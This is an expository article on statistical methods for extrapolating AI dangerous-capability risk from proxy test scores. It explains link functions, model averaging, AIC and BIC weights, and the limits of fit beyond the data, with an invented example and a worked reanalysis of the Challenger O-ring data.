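# Averaging over link functions when extrapolating AI capability from proxy tests

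## Proxy scores, anchor studies and the curve between them

Averaging over link functions is a statistical method for predicting an outcome from a score when several curves could connect the two and the data do not show which is right. In AI safety, the method applies to dangerous capabilities. For example, a developer may want to know whether a new model would let untrained people carry out a hazardous laboratory procedure. Testing this directly takes volunteers, a laboratory and a lot of money, so the developer gives the model a cheap test and infers the answer from its score.

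A *proxy score* is a model's result on a cheap test that stands in for a capability that is costly to measure. An *anchor study* is an expensive, more realistic study that measures the outcome directly, using a model whose proxy score is known. The outcome is often *uplift*, which is how much more people with an AI model achieve than people without one. Each anchor study supplies one point that ties a score to an outcome. Few such studies exist in biology, and the model being assessed may well score higher than any model in them. Estimating its outcome then requires drawing a curve through the points and extending it past the last one. Here, that curve is called the *link function*, the assumed rule that turns a proxy score into an expected outcome.

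### Arguing that a model cannot do something

Several large AI developers publish capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. A developer that wants to release a model without those safeguards must argue that the model is below the threshold. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) regard inability as the simplest and best understood reason to believe that a system will not do something. They start with the claim that a model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities and replace it with one that evidence can settle, that the model fails a set of vulnerability-finding exercises. This substitution is valid only if the exercises represent real conditions, an assumption they record as a separate side-claim.

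OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the cheap test part of the procedure. Every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that the model may have the capability. "Deep dives", such as laboratory studies and probing by outside experts, then supply evidence to check the automated results. But the deep dives are optional. If the scores stay under their indicative thresholds, an internal advisory group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further, so a cheap score can end the inquiry. (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and the details may have changed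 since.)

Some of these judgements are now close. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model below the company's second biology threshold, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, but "with some uncertainty". Anthropic reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with it but complained that the company had not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. By contrast, after preliminary tests in August, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put the model at that level.

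A developer hardly needs a curve relating proxy scores to real capability when its model is far below a threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the older form of the argument: specialists design proxy tasks so that a model unable to do them could not carry out the dangerous plan either, and the developer shows that the model fails them even after extra training on those tasks. If the model fails them all, the argument depends on the choice of tasks and on how hard the developer tried to make the model succeed. That argument no longer works if the model passes half of them. The developer then needs a curve to estimate how much real capability goes with a score of 50%, and how much would go with 70%.

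A proxy score can make a model look more capable than it is, or miss something it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that benchmarks often overstate how useful a system is in practice, and also that results depend so much on the chosen examples and prompts that inability is hard to prove with high confidence. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) accepts that researchers must use safe stand-in tasks for ethical and security reasons, but proposes that a proxy should first predict performance on similar tasks, for instance with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, before anyone extends it to dissimilar ones. (R² compares a prediction's errors with those from guessing the average; 1 is perfect.) A proxy that barely passes this test still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

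Goemans and colleagues decline to attach numbers to the risk. They chose a qualitative threshold because they thought tying test results to a numerical one would suggest a rigour that the field lacks. That is a fair warning about false precision, but a qualitative threshold still relies on an implicit curve, because anyone who sets a pass mark on a proxy test has judged where the real capability becomes worrying, without showing the reasoning. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, make the curve explicit. They ask experts to suppose that a given benchmark task is the hardest one a model can do, and then to estimate a quantity such as the chance that a criminal group with access to the model could develop a certain kind of malware. They aim for about five tasks of rising difficulty, and the resulting points can later be "inter- and extrapolated"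 into a function. An earlier exercise, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), offers its estimates as a rough guide for future models, based on their scores on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. The points in both works come from expert judgement rather than trials, but the step from points to curve is the same as it would be with trial results.

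### An illustration

Suppose we have a test of laboratory troubleshooting, scored in percent correct, and three anchor studies. In each study, 1,000 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure with help from one model.

| Proxy score of the model | Novices who succeed |
|---|---|
| 40 | 10% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 60 | 22% |

The *observed range* is the span of proxy scores that the anchor studies cover, here 40 to 60. A new model scores 85, above this range. The *decision threshold* is the outcome level at which the decision changes, for example to require stronger safeguards, and here it is a success rate of 40%. The *crossing score* is the proxy score at which a fitted curve reaches the decision threshold.

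A straight line through the first and last anchors gives 16% at the middle anchor and reaches the 40% threshold at a score of 90, so it puts the new model below the threshold, at 37%. An S-shaped logistic curve through the same two anchors gives 15% at the middle anchor and reaches the threshold at a score of about 78, which puts the new model above it, at 47%. At the middle anchor, the curves differ by one percentage point, which is less than the margin of error of about two points either way in a trial of 1,000 people.

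### The candidate curves

Six curves recur in work of this kind. In the formulas, p is the probability of success at proxy score x. The analyst estimates the coefficients a and b from the anchors, with b above zero so that the curve rises. exp(z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power z.

| Curve | Formula | At high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | p = a + bx | The probability rises by the same amount for every point and in the end passes 1, which is impossible. |
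| Logit | p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx))) | The curve is steepest at one half, then bends over and closes in on 1. |
| Probit | p = Φ(a + bx), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution | It looks almost like the logit curve but closes the last gap to 1 faster. |
| Complementary log-log | p = 1 − exp(−exp(a + bx)) | It leaves 0 slowly and then runs up to 1 more abruptly than logit or probit. |
| Log | p = exp(a + bx) | Every point multiplies the probability by the same factor, so the curve keeps steepening and passes 1. |
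| Logistic with a ceiling | p = c / (1 + exp(−(a + bx))), with c below 1 | It levels off at c, and if c is below the decision threshold it never crosses. |

In regression, "link function" has a narrower meaning. Scholz and Bürkner (2023), in *Posterior accuracy and calibration under misspecification in Bayesian generalized linear models*, give the standard definition, in which the link transforms the expected outcome so that it equals a linear expression such as a + bx, and the inverse link turns that expression back into an expected outcome. The logit link, for example, is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. The S-curve becomes a straight line when this quantity is plotted against the score. The looser sense covers any assumed mapping from score to outcome. It includes a logistic curve with an unknown ceiling, which is not a link in the strict sense because the analyst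 has to estimate a number inside the transformation itself. It also includes a line drawn by hand through five expert judgements. The looser sense is the useful one for thresholds, because a wrong mapping misleads whether or not it is a link in the strict sense.

Rodríguez, in *Other Choices of Link*, derives the standard links from a hidden quantity. In this model, each novice has an unobserved level of readiness, equal to a + bx plus a random term for differences between people, and succeeds if that level exceeds a fixed bar. The success rate follows the probit curve if the random term is normal, the logit curve if it is logistic, and the complementary log-log curve if it has an extreme-value distribution, which is lopsided. The complementary log-log curve also describes a task that succeeds if at least one of many independent chances succeeds, provided the expected number of successes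 grows exponentially with the score. Choosing one of these links therefore amounts to a claim about how people differ or how a task comes to succeed. The linear and log curves have no such rationale at high scores, where they give impossible probabilities, but either may work well over a short range. The ceiling represents failures that advice would not prevent, such as those caused by clumsy hands or contaminated samples.

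Nobody can observe the hidden quantity directly, and success rates give little information about its distribution. Rodríguez notes that logit and probit are almost linear functions of each other for probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and that distinguishing the complementary log-log from either would take extremely large samples. Scholz and Bürkner left probit out of a simulation of more than a million models because its results would have been nearly indistinguishable from those of logit. This near-equivalence is reassuring for describing existing data but not for extrapolating, because fit within the observed range cannot determine which curve to use.

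### Uncertainty within a curve and between curves

The likelihood of a curve is the probability that the studies would produce the results they did if that curve were the true one. Analysts usually fit a curve by picking the coefficients that maximize its likelihood.

*Parametric uncertainty* is uncertainty about a curve's coefficients once its form is assumed. It arises because a finite trial can't determine the coefficients exactly. In the illustration, an analyst who assumes a straight line can calculate how much chance variation among the novices might have tilted it, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 43% for the new model. *Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about which form of curve is right. The interval doesn't include this uncertainty because the calculation assumes a line, and the logistic curve's estimate of 47% falls outside it. Larger trials at the same three scores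 would narrow the interval around the line's estimate, but they would need many participants to distinguish the two curves, which give 15% and 16% at the middle anchor.

Published intervals often cover only parametric uncertainty. Murray and colleagues state that their experts' confidence intervals express uncertainty "within the bounds of the model". A reader who takes such an interval for the whole uncertainty will be too confident, and cannot tell from the interval by how much.

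Statisticians have long treated the link as an unknown. *Choosing the link function and accounting for link uncertainty* (2006) compares families of links by approximate Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model accounts for the data than another, and carries the remaining uncertainty about the link into the analysis. Any such method starts with a *candidate set*, the link functions that the analyst considers, and gives every other function zero weight. A *model weight* is one candidate's share in the average of the predictions, and the weights sum to one. With equal weights on the line and the logistic curve, the new model's expected success rate is 42%, just over the threshold. An *envelope* uses no weights and gives the range from the lowest to the highest answer among the candidates, here 37% to 47% for the success rate and 78 to 90 for the crossing score.

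### The scale of the score

All of this treats the proxy score as a measurement on an evenly spaced scale, and there is little reason to. A test result can be expressed as percent correct or as the log-odds of a correct answer, among other ways. These two scales rank models in the same order but space them differently. On the log-odds scale, the step from 80% to 90% is twice as long as the step from 50% to 60%. A relation that is linear on one scale is therefore curved on the other.

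The effect on a crossing score can be large. If the proxy scores of the same three anchors are converted to log-odds, a straight line through the first and last still passes the anchors at 10%, 16% and 22%, so it fits the data as well as the line in percent correct. But the new line reaches 40% at a proxy score of about 84, while the old one reaches it at 90. A model that scores 85 is therefore above the threshold on the new line and below it on the old one, even though only the units of the horizontal axis have changed.

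Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a constant, changes a and b but not the predictions. Rodríguez makes the same point about the hidden quantity behind the links, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. Bending the scale, so that some gaps between scores grow relative to others, can change the predictions. Test designers do this all the time without meaning to. If they had written more hard questions and fewer easy ones, the same models would have come out in much the same order but with different gaps between them, and there is no reason to call either set of gaps the true one.

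Usually, then, we can safely assume only the direction of the relation. A model that does better on the test is probably at least as much help in the laboratory. Above the observed range, this assumption narrows the estimate very little. In the illustration, it places the new model's success rate between 22%, the rate at the highest anchor, and 100%.

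## A constructed example: five anchors that fit every curve

The data in this example are invented so that readers can check every number by hand. Suppose there are five anchor studies like those in the earlier illustration, but with only 40 novices each. The five models have proxy scores from 10 to 50 on a 100-point test, and the decision threshold is again a success rate of 40%.

| Proxy score | Participants | Successes | Success rate |
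|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 20 | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |
| 30 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 40 | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 50 | 40 | 8 | 20% |

### Five fits

Each candidate curve has two coefficients, a and b, fitted by maximum likelihood. The logarithm of the likelihood is easier to work with because it is a sum over anchors. An anchor with y successes among 40 people contributes y·log(p) + (40 − y)·log(1 − p), where p is the curve's value at that anchor's score. For example, the last anchor has 8 successes at a score of 50, so a curve that passes through 20% there gets 8·log(0.2) + 32·log(0.8), or about −20.0, from that anchor. Totals closer to zero mean a better fit.

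| Curve | Log-likelihood | Success rate at 50 | Success rate at 80 | Crossing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −68.617 | 18.6% | 29% | 111 |
| Probit | −68.533 | 19.9% | 41% | 79 |
| Logit | −68.531 | 20.2% | 45% | 75 |
| Complementary log-log | −68.532 | 20.2% | 49% | 72 |
| Log | −68.534 | 20.3% | 57% | 70 |

The data are only about 9% more probable under the logit curve, which fits best, than under the straight line, which fits worst (a log-likelihood difference of 0.086). But the line puts a model that scores 80 well below the threshold, while the other four curves put it above. The line reaches only 36% success at a score of 100, so an analyst who trusted it would conclude that no model could reach the threshold, even with a perfect score. The log curve predicts more than 100% success at scores above about 97.

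No other curve could do much better. A curve that passed exactly through all five success rates would have a log-likelihood of −68.524, the highest possible, and the logit curve is within 0.008 of that. (The counts are smoother than real ones would be. Real results would scatter around any smooth curve and lower all five log-likelihoods.)

With so few participants, parametric uncertainty is also large. Under the logit curve, the approximate 95% interval for the success rate at 80 is 15% to 79%, which is wider than the whole spread of estimates in the table. Larger trials would narrow this interval but would not settle which curve to use. If a hundred times as many participants produced exactly the same success rates, the logit interval would shrink to about 41% to 49%. Every difference in log-likelihood would grow a hundredfold, which would rule out the straight line by odds of about 5,000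 to one. But the log-likelihoods of the other four curves would still be within 0.3 of each other, and their estimates would still range from 41% to 57%.

### Why the likelihood cannot choose

The general result takes a few lines to prove. Call the anchors' scores x₁ to x₅, and let study i have nᵢ participants and yᵢ successes. If f is the true curve, the probability of the observed results is

L(f) = C × ∏ f(xᵢ)^yᵢ × (1 − f(xᵢ))^(nᵢ − yᵢ)

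where ∏ means the product over the five studies and C is a constant that does not depend on the curve. The curve enters this formula only through its values at the five scores. Now take a second curve g that agrees with f at those scores and differs from it anywhere else. Then L(f) = L(g). By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing data equal the odds before multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods:

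P(f | data) / P(g | data) = [P(f) / P(g)] × [L(f) / L(g)] = P(f) / P(g)

The data therefore do not change the odds between f and g, however many participants there are and whatever values the two curves take beyond the last anchor.

For example, we can follow the fitted logit curve up to a score of 50 and then continue it in two ways. In one version the success rate stays at 20% above that, and in the other it climbs to 90% by a score of 60. Both versions have a log-likelihood of −68.531, so someone who thought the first was ten times as likely as the second before the trials should still think so afterwards.

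Nearly the same rule holds for curves that nearly agree at the anchors. If their log-likelihoods differ by at most d, the data can change the odds between them by a factor of at most e^d. For the fitted logit and log curves, this factor is 1.003.

A Bayesian comparison of families of curves averages each family's likelihood over the possible values of a and b, weighted by the analyst's prior, instead of using the best-fitting pair. One family can therefore score higher than another even when their best fits are equal. But this advantage comes from the prior on the coefficients and from fit at the anchors. If two families, with their priors, imply the same beliefs about the five success rates, the data cannot separate them. Bayesian model averaging has the same limit because it weights each family by its posterior probability.

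Information about the region above the last anchor has to come from something other than the anchors. We can easily rule out the log curve near the top of the scale, because it gives impossible probabilities there. Zorn (2016), in *Four Reasons To Use Logit*, recommends the logit curve as a default when theory does not favour any particular distribution, partly because it follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the distribution that assumes least beyond what is known. This is a reasonable way to choose one curve for describing data, but it gives no evidence that novices helped by a model scoring 80 would succeed 45% of the time rather than 57%.

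### Why smooth curves nearly coincide over a short range

The close fits in the table don't depend on the particular counts chosen, because any smooth curve looks like a straight line with a slight bend over a short enough range. Two free coefficients let every candidate match the right level and slope near the middle of the data, so the candidates differ there only in how much they bend.

These differences can be calculated. Suppose that each curve passes through a success rate of 10% with the same slope s. Its second derivative, which measures how fast the slope itself is rising, is then s² times a number that depends only on the link:

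| Curve | Second derivative at p = 0.1, divided by s² |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0 |
| Probit | 7.3 |
| Logit | 8.9 |
| Complementary log-log | 9.4 |
| Log | 10 |

The more a curve bends upward at 10%, the lower the score at which it reaches the threshold. But the bend has little effect near the middle anchor, because its contribution grows with the square of the distance from that anchor. The success rate there rises by about 3.6 percentage points for every ten points of score. With that slope, the difference in bend puts the log curve only 0.7 percentage points above the probit curve at a distance of 20 points, where the data end. At a distance of 50 points, it contributes 4.4 percentage points. Terms in the cube and higher powers of the distance grow even faster, and by a score of 80 the actual gap between the two fitted curves is 16 percentage points.

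Low success rates make the link functions even harder to tell apart. When p is small, the odds p/(1 − p) and the quantity inside the complementary log-log link, −log(1 − p), are both almost equal to p. The logit, complementary log-log and log curves therefore all approach the same exponential curve. Trials of dangerous capabilities may well produce anchors in this range, since the models tested first will usually be those that help least.

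The straight line has no bend and still fits almost as well. Statistical Horizons, a site about statistical methods, notes that linear and logistic models often give practically indistinguishable results. The logistic curve fits better only when the log-odds are linear in the score and the probability is not, and over a short range both can be nearly linear.

William Feller, a probability theorist, objected to the same thing in studies of population growth. *Properties of Binary Link Functions* quotes his complaint about an "unbelievably huge literature" that tried to establish a law of logistic growth. He argued that a good logistic fit is weak support for such a law when other curves fit the same observations just as well.

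### Telling logit from probit

Logit and probit are the hardest pair to separate because their curves are nearly the same. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the scaling factor between their coefficients as about 1.7. Even with the best rescaling, the complementary log-log curve is much further from logit, and so is the cauchit curve, which comes from a distribution with very heavy tails.

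Chambers and Cox (1967), in *Discrimination Between Alternative Binary Response Models*, worked out how much data it takes to tell logit from probit. For experiments with three dose levels, they calculated the power of a significance test, which is the chance that it rejects a wrong curve. They tested logit against probit as the alternative, then the reverse. From the results they derived the dose spacing that best separates the curves. With that spacing, an experiment still needed about 1,000 observations for "even modest sensitivity".

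Later work has not solved this problem. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, describes a study by Chen and Tsurumi that tried five measures of fit, including the AIC (explained below). They too needed at least 1,000 observations. None of the measures was very effective when successes and failures were about equally common, and only two were very effective when the split was uneven.

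The figure of 1,000 is optimistic for anchor studies, because Chambers and Cox chose their doses to separate the curves. The two curves differ mainly in the tails, and Zorn quotes Aldrich and Nelson as saying that logit and probit give noticeably different results only with many observations at extreme probabilities. In the invented data, the success rates run from 5% to 20%, and the fitted logit and probit curves never differ by more than about 0.2 percentage points at an anchor. If the logit curve were true, a test at the 5% level would need roughly 100,000 participants, spread over the same five scores, to have an even chance of rejecting probit, and no one will run a biology trial that large.

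### Cross-validation inside the range

Cross-validation fits a curve to part of the data and checks its predictions against the rest. This guards against overfitting, where a flexible curve follows the noise in the data. It does not test extrapolation, because the scores used for testing are still inside the observed range.

The toughest version of this test that the anchors allow is to hold out the one at 50 and fit the curves to the other four. The predictions for 50 then range from 17% for the straight line to 21% for the log curve. The observed rate is 20%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the result is consistent with every curve. The log-likelihoods of the held-out result differ by about 0.1, much as before. This test extrapolates by only 10 points, whereas a model that scores 80 is 30 points beyond the last anchor.

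*On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (2015) judges links by test error, on the view that a method is best measured by how well it generalizes to the whole population. It finds logit and probit equivalent for data with few or moderately many predictors. This conclusion is fair for new cases drawn from the same population as the old ones, but it doesn't extend to a more capable AI model, whose score lies outside the range of all earlier test data.

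### When fit does discriminate

Fit can distinguish between curves once the data cover the range where the curves diverge. Osei (2026), in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, demonstrates this clearly because the data were simulated and could be extended at will. The simulated system used predicted outcomes to divide a budget between two groups of people so that their predicted benefits were equal. Osei measured how inequality in the true benefits changed as the prediction error, σ, increased.

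Osei first varied σ from 0 to 3, with 100 simulated populations at each of 16 values, and compared five curves. The square-root curve was clearly wrong, with errors ten times those of the alternatives. The fitted power law had an exponent of about 0.97, making it almost a straight line. Two curves that level off fitted measurably better, but they levelled off at values of σ far outside the tested range. Osei concluded that the data were consistent with both real saturation and a slowly bending curve that resembled it.

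Osei then extended σ to 20. The straight line now had errors 30 times those of the best curve, which was an exponential approach to a ceiling, c(1 − e^(−σ/τ)), where c is the ceiling and τ sets how quickly the curve approaches it. The fitted τ also fell, from about 8.3 on the short range to 3.95 on the long range. The curve starts with a slope of c/τ, so for a given starting slope, doubling τ doubles the ceiling. An analyst who had guessed the right family from the short range could still have estimated the ceiling at about twice its correct value.

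Osei points out that the structure of the problem had already ruled out a straight line that rises forever, because the budget and the shares people could receive were limited. The short-range data could not rule it out. Similar knowledge of how a laboratory procedure is structured could justify a ceiling on novices' success.

Links other than logit and probit can also be easier to tell apart. In *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models*, Koenker and Yoon (2006) argue against the belief that all links are essentially indistinguishable because those two are. They studied a family of links with adjustable tails, running from the heavy-tailed cauchit to probit. In their simulations, the predictors were spread widely enough to produce many near-certain outcomes. A sample of 500 gave about a 50% chance of telling one heavy-tailed link from another with somewhat lighter tails, and a sample of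 1,000 gave about an 80% chance. They suggest at least 500 observations as a rule of thumb. These samples are far smaller than 100,000 because these links differ more and the data cover the regions where they differ.

In the invented example, an anchor at 80 would help in the same way. The straight line predicts 29% success there and the log curve 57%, a difference that a test with only 40 participants could probably detect. The logit and probit curves predict 45% and 41%, so they would still be hard to tell apart.

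### AIC, AICc and BIC weights

Analysts often turn measures of fit into model weights. The most common measure is Akaike's information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = −2·log L + 2K

where log L is the curve's maximized log-likelihood and K is the number of coefficients fitted. Lower is better. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, explain where the penalty comes from. The aim is to estimate how much information is lost when a curve stands in for the truth. A curve's log-likelihood on the data used to fit it is too flattering for this purpose, by about K on average, so the AIC subtracts K and then multiplies by −2 for historical reasons. The estimate concerns new data from the same distribution as the old. Success rates at scores that no study has covered play no part in it.

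For small samples there is a corrected version, where n is the number of observations:

AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1) / (n − K − 1)

Burnham and Anderson recommend it unless n/K is above about 40 for the candidate with the most coefficients.

The Bayesian information criterion replaces the penalty 2K with one that grows with the sample:

BIC = −2·log L + K·log n

The BIC approximates the result of a full Bayesian comparison. According to Wagenmakers and Farrell (2004), in *AIC model selection using Akaike weights*, the BIC assumes that one of the candidates is true and measures belief in each, while the AIC estimates how far each is from the truth and allows that all may be wrong.

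For any of these criteria, a candidate's weight is exp(−Δ/2) divided by the sum of exp(−Δ/2) over all candidates, where Δ is the candidate's value on the criterion minus the lowest value in the set. As a rule of thumb, Burnham and Anderson regard a candidate with Δ of 2 or less as having substantial support, and one with Δ above 10 as having essentially none.

In the invented data, the largest Δ is 0.17. The straight line gets a weight of 0.187, and the other four curves get between 0.203 and 0.204 each. All five curves have two coefficients, so the penalties cancel and AICc and BIC give the same weights. Because the weights are nearly equal, the weighted and plain averages of the success rates at 80 are both 44%.

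The average then depends mostly on which curves are in the candidate set. Logit and probit have similar shapes, and including both gives their common shape two-fifths of the weight. Suppose the analyst adds a logistic curve with a ceiling fixed in advance at 30%, reasoning that most novices lack the manual skill. This curve never reaches the threshold. Its log-likelihood is −68.555, better than the straight line's, so it gets a weight of about 0.17 and lowers the average from 44% to 41%.

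*Stacking*, another way to set weights, chooses them jointly so that the weighted average of the candidates' predictions does as well as possible on held-out data. This handles near-duplicates better, since a second copy of a curve adds nothing to the average and need not get extra weight. But stacking scores the average by cross-validation, which can barely distinguish candidates that predict the held-out anchors almost equally well. Many sets of weights then score almost the same, and small random variations in the data can move most of the weight from one curve to another.

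### The ceiling and the meaning of n

AIC and BIC can rank candidates differently when the candidates have different numbers of coefficients. In a hypothetical case from Wagenmakers and Farrell with 240 observations, adding a third coefficient raises the log-likelihood from −100 to −98. Among their five candidates, the larger model has an AIC weight of 0.61, compared with 0.22 for the smaller one, but the BIC weights are 0.31 for the larger model and 0.64 for the smaller.

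For dangerous capabilities, the important third coefficient is a ceiling. Estimating it from the data instead of fixing it in advance improves on the logit curve's log-likelihood by less than 0.001. The ceiling curve's weight therefore depends almost entirely on the penalty, which for the AICc and BIC depends on n. Wagenmakers and Farrell define n as the number of observations that enter into the likelihood. In the invented data, that could mean five anchor counts or 200 individual results. Either reading is consistent with the likelihood formula, because the two versions of the likelihood differ only by a constant that is the same for every curve.

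| Criterion | Extra penalty for the ceiling | Weight of the ceiling curve among six |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.0 | 7% |
| AICc, n = 5 | 20 | 0.001% |
| AICc, n = 200 | 2.1 | 7% |
| BIC, n = 5 | 1.6 | 8% |
| BIC, n = 200 | 5.3 | 1.4% |

With n = 5, the AICc penalty is 10 for a curve with two coefficients and 30 for a curve with three. That difference of 20 leaves the ceiling with almost no weight, although the data contain no evidence against it. With four coefficients, as in a curve with both a ceiling and a floor for novices who would succeed unaided, the formula divides by zero. With n = 200, the extra penalty for the third coefficient is close to the ordinary AIC's, and the ceiling keeps a weight of 7%. The BIC, by contrast, penalizes the ceiling more as n grows.

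The AIC and the BIC can be read as using different priors over the candidate curves. The BIC weights correspond to equal prior probabilities. Burnham and Anderson show that the AIC follows from a Bayesian argument if the prior probability of each curve depends on its number of coefficients and on the sample size. With 200 observations, this prior makes a curve about five times as probable for each coefficient it adds. Neither prior is based on knowledge about novices or laboratories.

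If the 200 participants succeed or fail independently, given the model that helps them, the natural count is 200. If people in the same study share an instructor, equipment or a batch of reagents, their results tend to be correlated, and the effective number of observations is somewhere between 5 and 200. An analyst who computes the AICc with software defaults may make this choice without noticing, because the software sets n to the number of rows in the data file, and the same trials can be stored as five rows or as 200.

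## The Challenger O-rings: averaging over links on real data

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after take-off on January 28, 1986, killing everyone on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The boosters had six of these "field joints" in total, each sealed by two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F, and no shuttle had launched below 53°F. Estimating the risk therefore meant extending a curve well past the data, with temperature in place of the proxy score and earlier flights in place of anchor studies.

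*Challenger* (Cherry) reprints an account by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) of the night before the launch. Engineers and managers discussed a plot of damaged O-rings against temperature that left out every flight without damage. The remaining points formed a U, and the group concluded that the flight record showed no effect of temperature. Some participants still wanted to wait for warmer weather, but Morton Thiokol, the company that made the rocket motors, recommended launching. The omitted flights were evidence that temperature mattered. *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (Simonoff, 1999) lists all 23 flights with data. The 16 without damage all took off at 66°F or above, and all four flights in colder weather had damage.

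| Launch temperature | Flights | Field joints | Joints with an eroded primary O-ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53°F | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 57–63°F | 3 | 18 | 3 |
| 66–69°F | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 70°F | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 54 | 0 |

### The analysis with one curve

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley asked what the data available that night implied about a launch at 31°F. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes their method. They treated the 138 joints as independent and fitted a logit curve for the probability of erosion at each temperature. They left out the pressure used to test the joints for leaks because it seemed to make little difference. The logit curve fitted well, and after checking some alternatives they relied on it alone. They measured uncertainty with a parametric bootstrap, repeatedly simulating new data from the fitted curve and refitting the curve each time.

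They put the probability of erosion in a given joint at 31°F at 0.88 on average, with a median of 0.95 and a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. Draper thought this too precise. Their distribution is close to a beta distribution with parameters 2.52 and 0.36, whose sum can be read as a number of observations. Their distribution therefore carries about as much information as data from three joints flown at 31°F, although the coldest flight had been 22 degrees warmer. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call the extrapolation "enormous", and the flights themselves span only 28 degrees.

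The definition of damage matters about as much as the choice of curve. On one flight at 75°F, gas blew past two O-rings without eroding them. The table above leaves these two cases out, as Draper did. Simonoff leaves out the whole flight and estimates a 0.96 probability of damage at 31°F from a logit curve. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* fits logit curves to two textbook versions of the data, which seem to count slightly different things. It gets 0.82 from the version that counts the two blow-by cases as damage and 0.99 from the other.

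### Bayesian model averaging, step by step

Draper's remedy was to average over six *structures*. A structure is everything about a model except the values of its coefficients, so it includes the link and the choice of predictors. Three of the structures have temperature as the only predictor and use different links (complementary log-log, logit and probit). Two more use the logit link and add either leak-test pressure or the square of temperature as a second predictor. The last gives every joint the same probability at every temperature, an assumption some people had favoured before the launch.

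The method starts with a prior probability P(Sᵢ) for each structure Sᵢ, and Draper gave each of the six structures a probability of 1/6. A structure left out of the set has probability zero, which no data can raise. The set can't include all possible structures, because even for ten yes-or-no outcomes, a fully general model has more than 1,000 free parameters, far more than ten observations could inform.

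The next step is to calculate how well each structure predicted the data x. This is its *marginal likelihood*, the likelihood averaged over the structure's coefficients θ according to their prior:

P(x | Sᵢ) = ∫ P(x | θ, Sᵢ) P(θ | Sᵢ) dθ

The integral is often hard to compute exactly. With many observations and vague priors, Draper uses the approximation

log P(x | Sᵢ) ≈ log Lᵢ − (kᵢ/2)·log n + (kᵢ/2)·log 2π

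where Lᵢ is the maximized likelihood, kᵢ the number of coefficients and n the number of observations, here 138 joints. The first two terms are the BIC divided by −2. Most users of the BIC drop the last term, but Draper found that it made the approximation more accurate.

Bayes' rule then gives the model weights:

wᵢ = P(Sᵢ) P(x | Sᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(x | Sⱼ)

The prediction for a new quantity y, here the probability of erosion at 31°F, is a mixture of the six separate predictions:

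P(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ P(y | x, Sᵢ)

Draper's results at 31°F were as follows.

| Structure | Mean | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log, temperature | 0.971 | 0.009 | 0.282 |
| Logit, temperature | 0.900 | 0.0227 | 0.286 |
| Probit, temperature | 0.854 | 0.0327 | 0.300 |
| Logit, temperature and pressure | 0.878 | 0.0307 | 0.064 |
| Logit, temperature and its square | 0.537 | 0.204 | 0.063 |
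| No effect of temperature | 0.051 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| Mixture | 0.88 | 0.0473 | |

The three links have equal priors and equal numbers of coefficients, so their weights differ only through their maximized likelihoods. Weights of 0.282 and 0.300 imply log-likelihoods within about 0.06 of each other. The invented example had a similar near-tie, and its links fell in the same order beyond the data, with probit lowest and complementary log-log highest. Apart from the flat line for no effect, all of Draper's curves are "virtually coincidental" over the temperatures of the earlier flights.

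The mixture has the same mean as the original analysis but is much less certain. Its 90% interval runs from 0.33 to 1, and the mixture holds about as much information as data from a single joint flown at 31°F.

### Where the extra variance comes from

The variance of a mixture splits into two parts. If structure i has mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and m is the mean of the mixture, then

variance = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)²

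The first sum is the *within-structure* variance, the average parametric uncertainty. The second is the *between-structure* variance, which measures how much the structures' means differ. Picking one curve sets the between-structure variance to zero. For the O-rings, the two parts are 0.0338 and 0.0135. Their total, 0.0473, is about twice the 0.0227 for the logit curve alone.

Little of this doubling comes from the choice of link. A mixture of only the three temperature-only curves has a variance of about 0.024, barely more than the logit curve alone. The curves' means differ by 12 percentage points, but each curve is so uncertain at 31°F that this disagreement adds little to the total variance.

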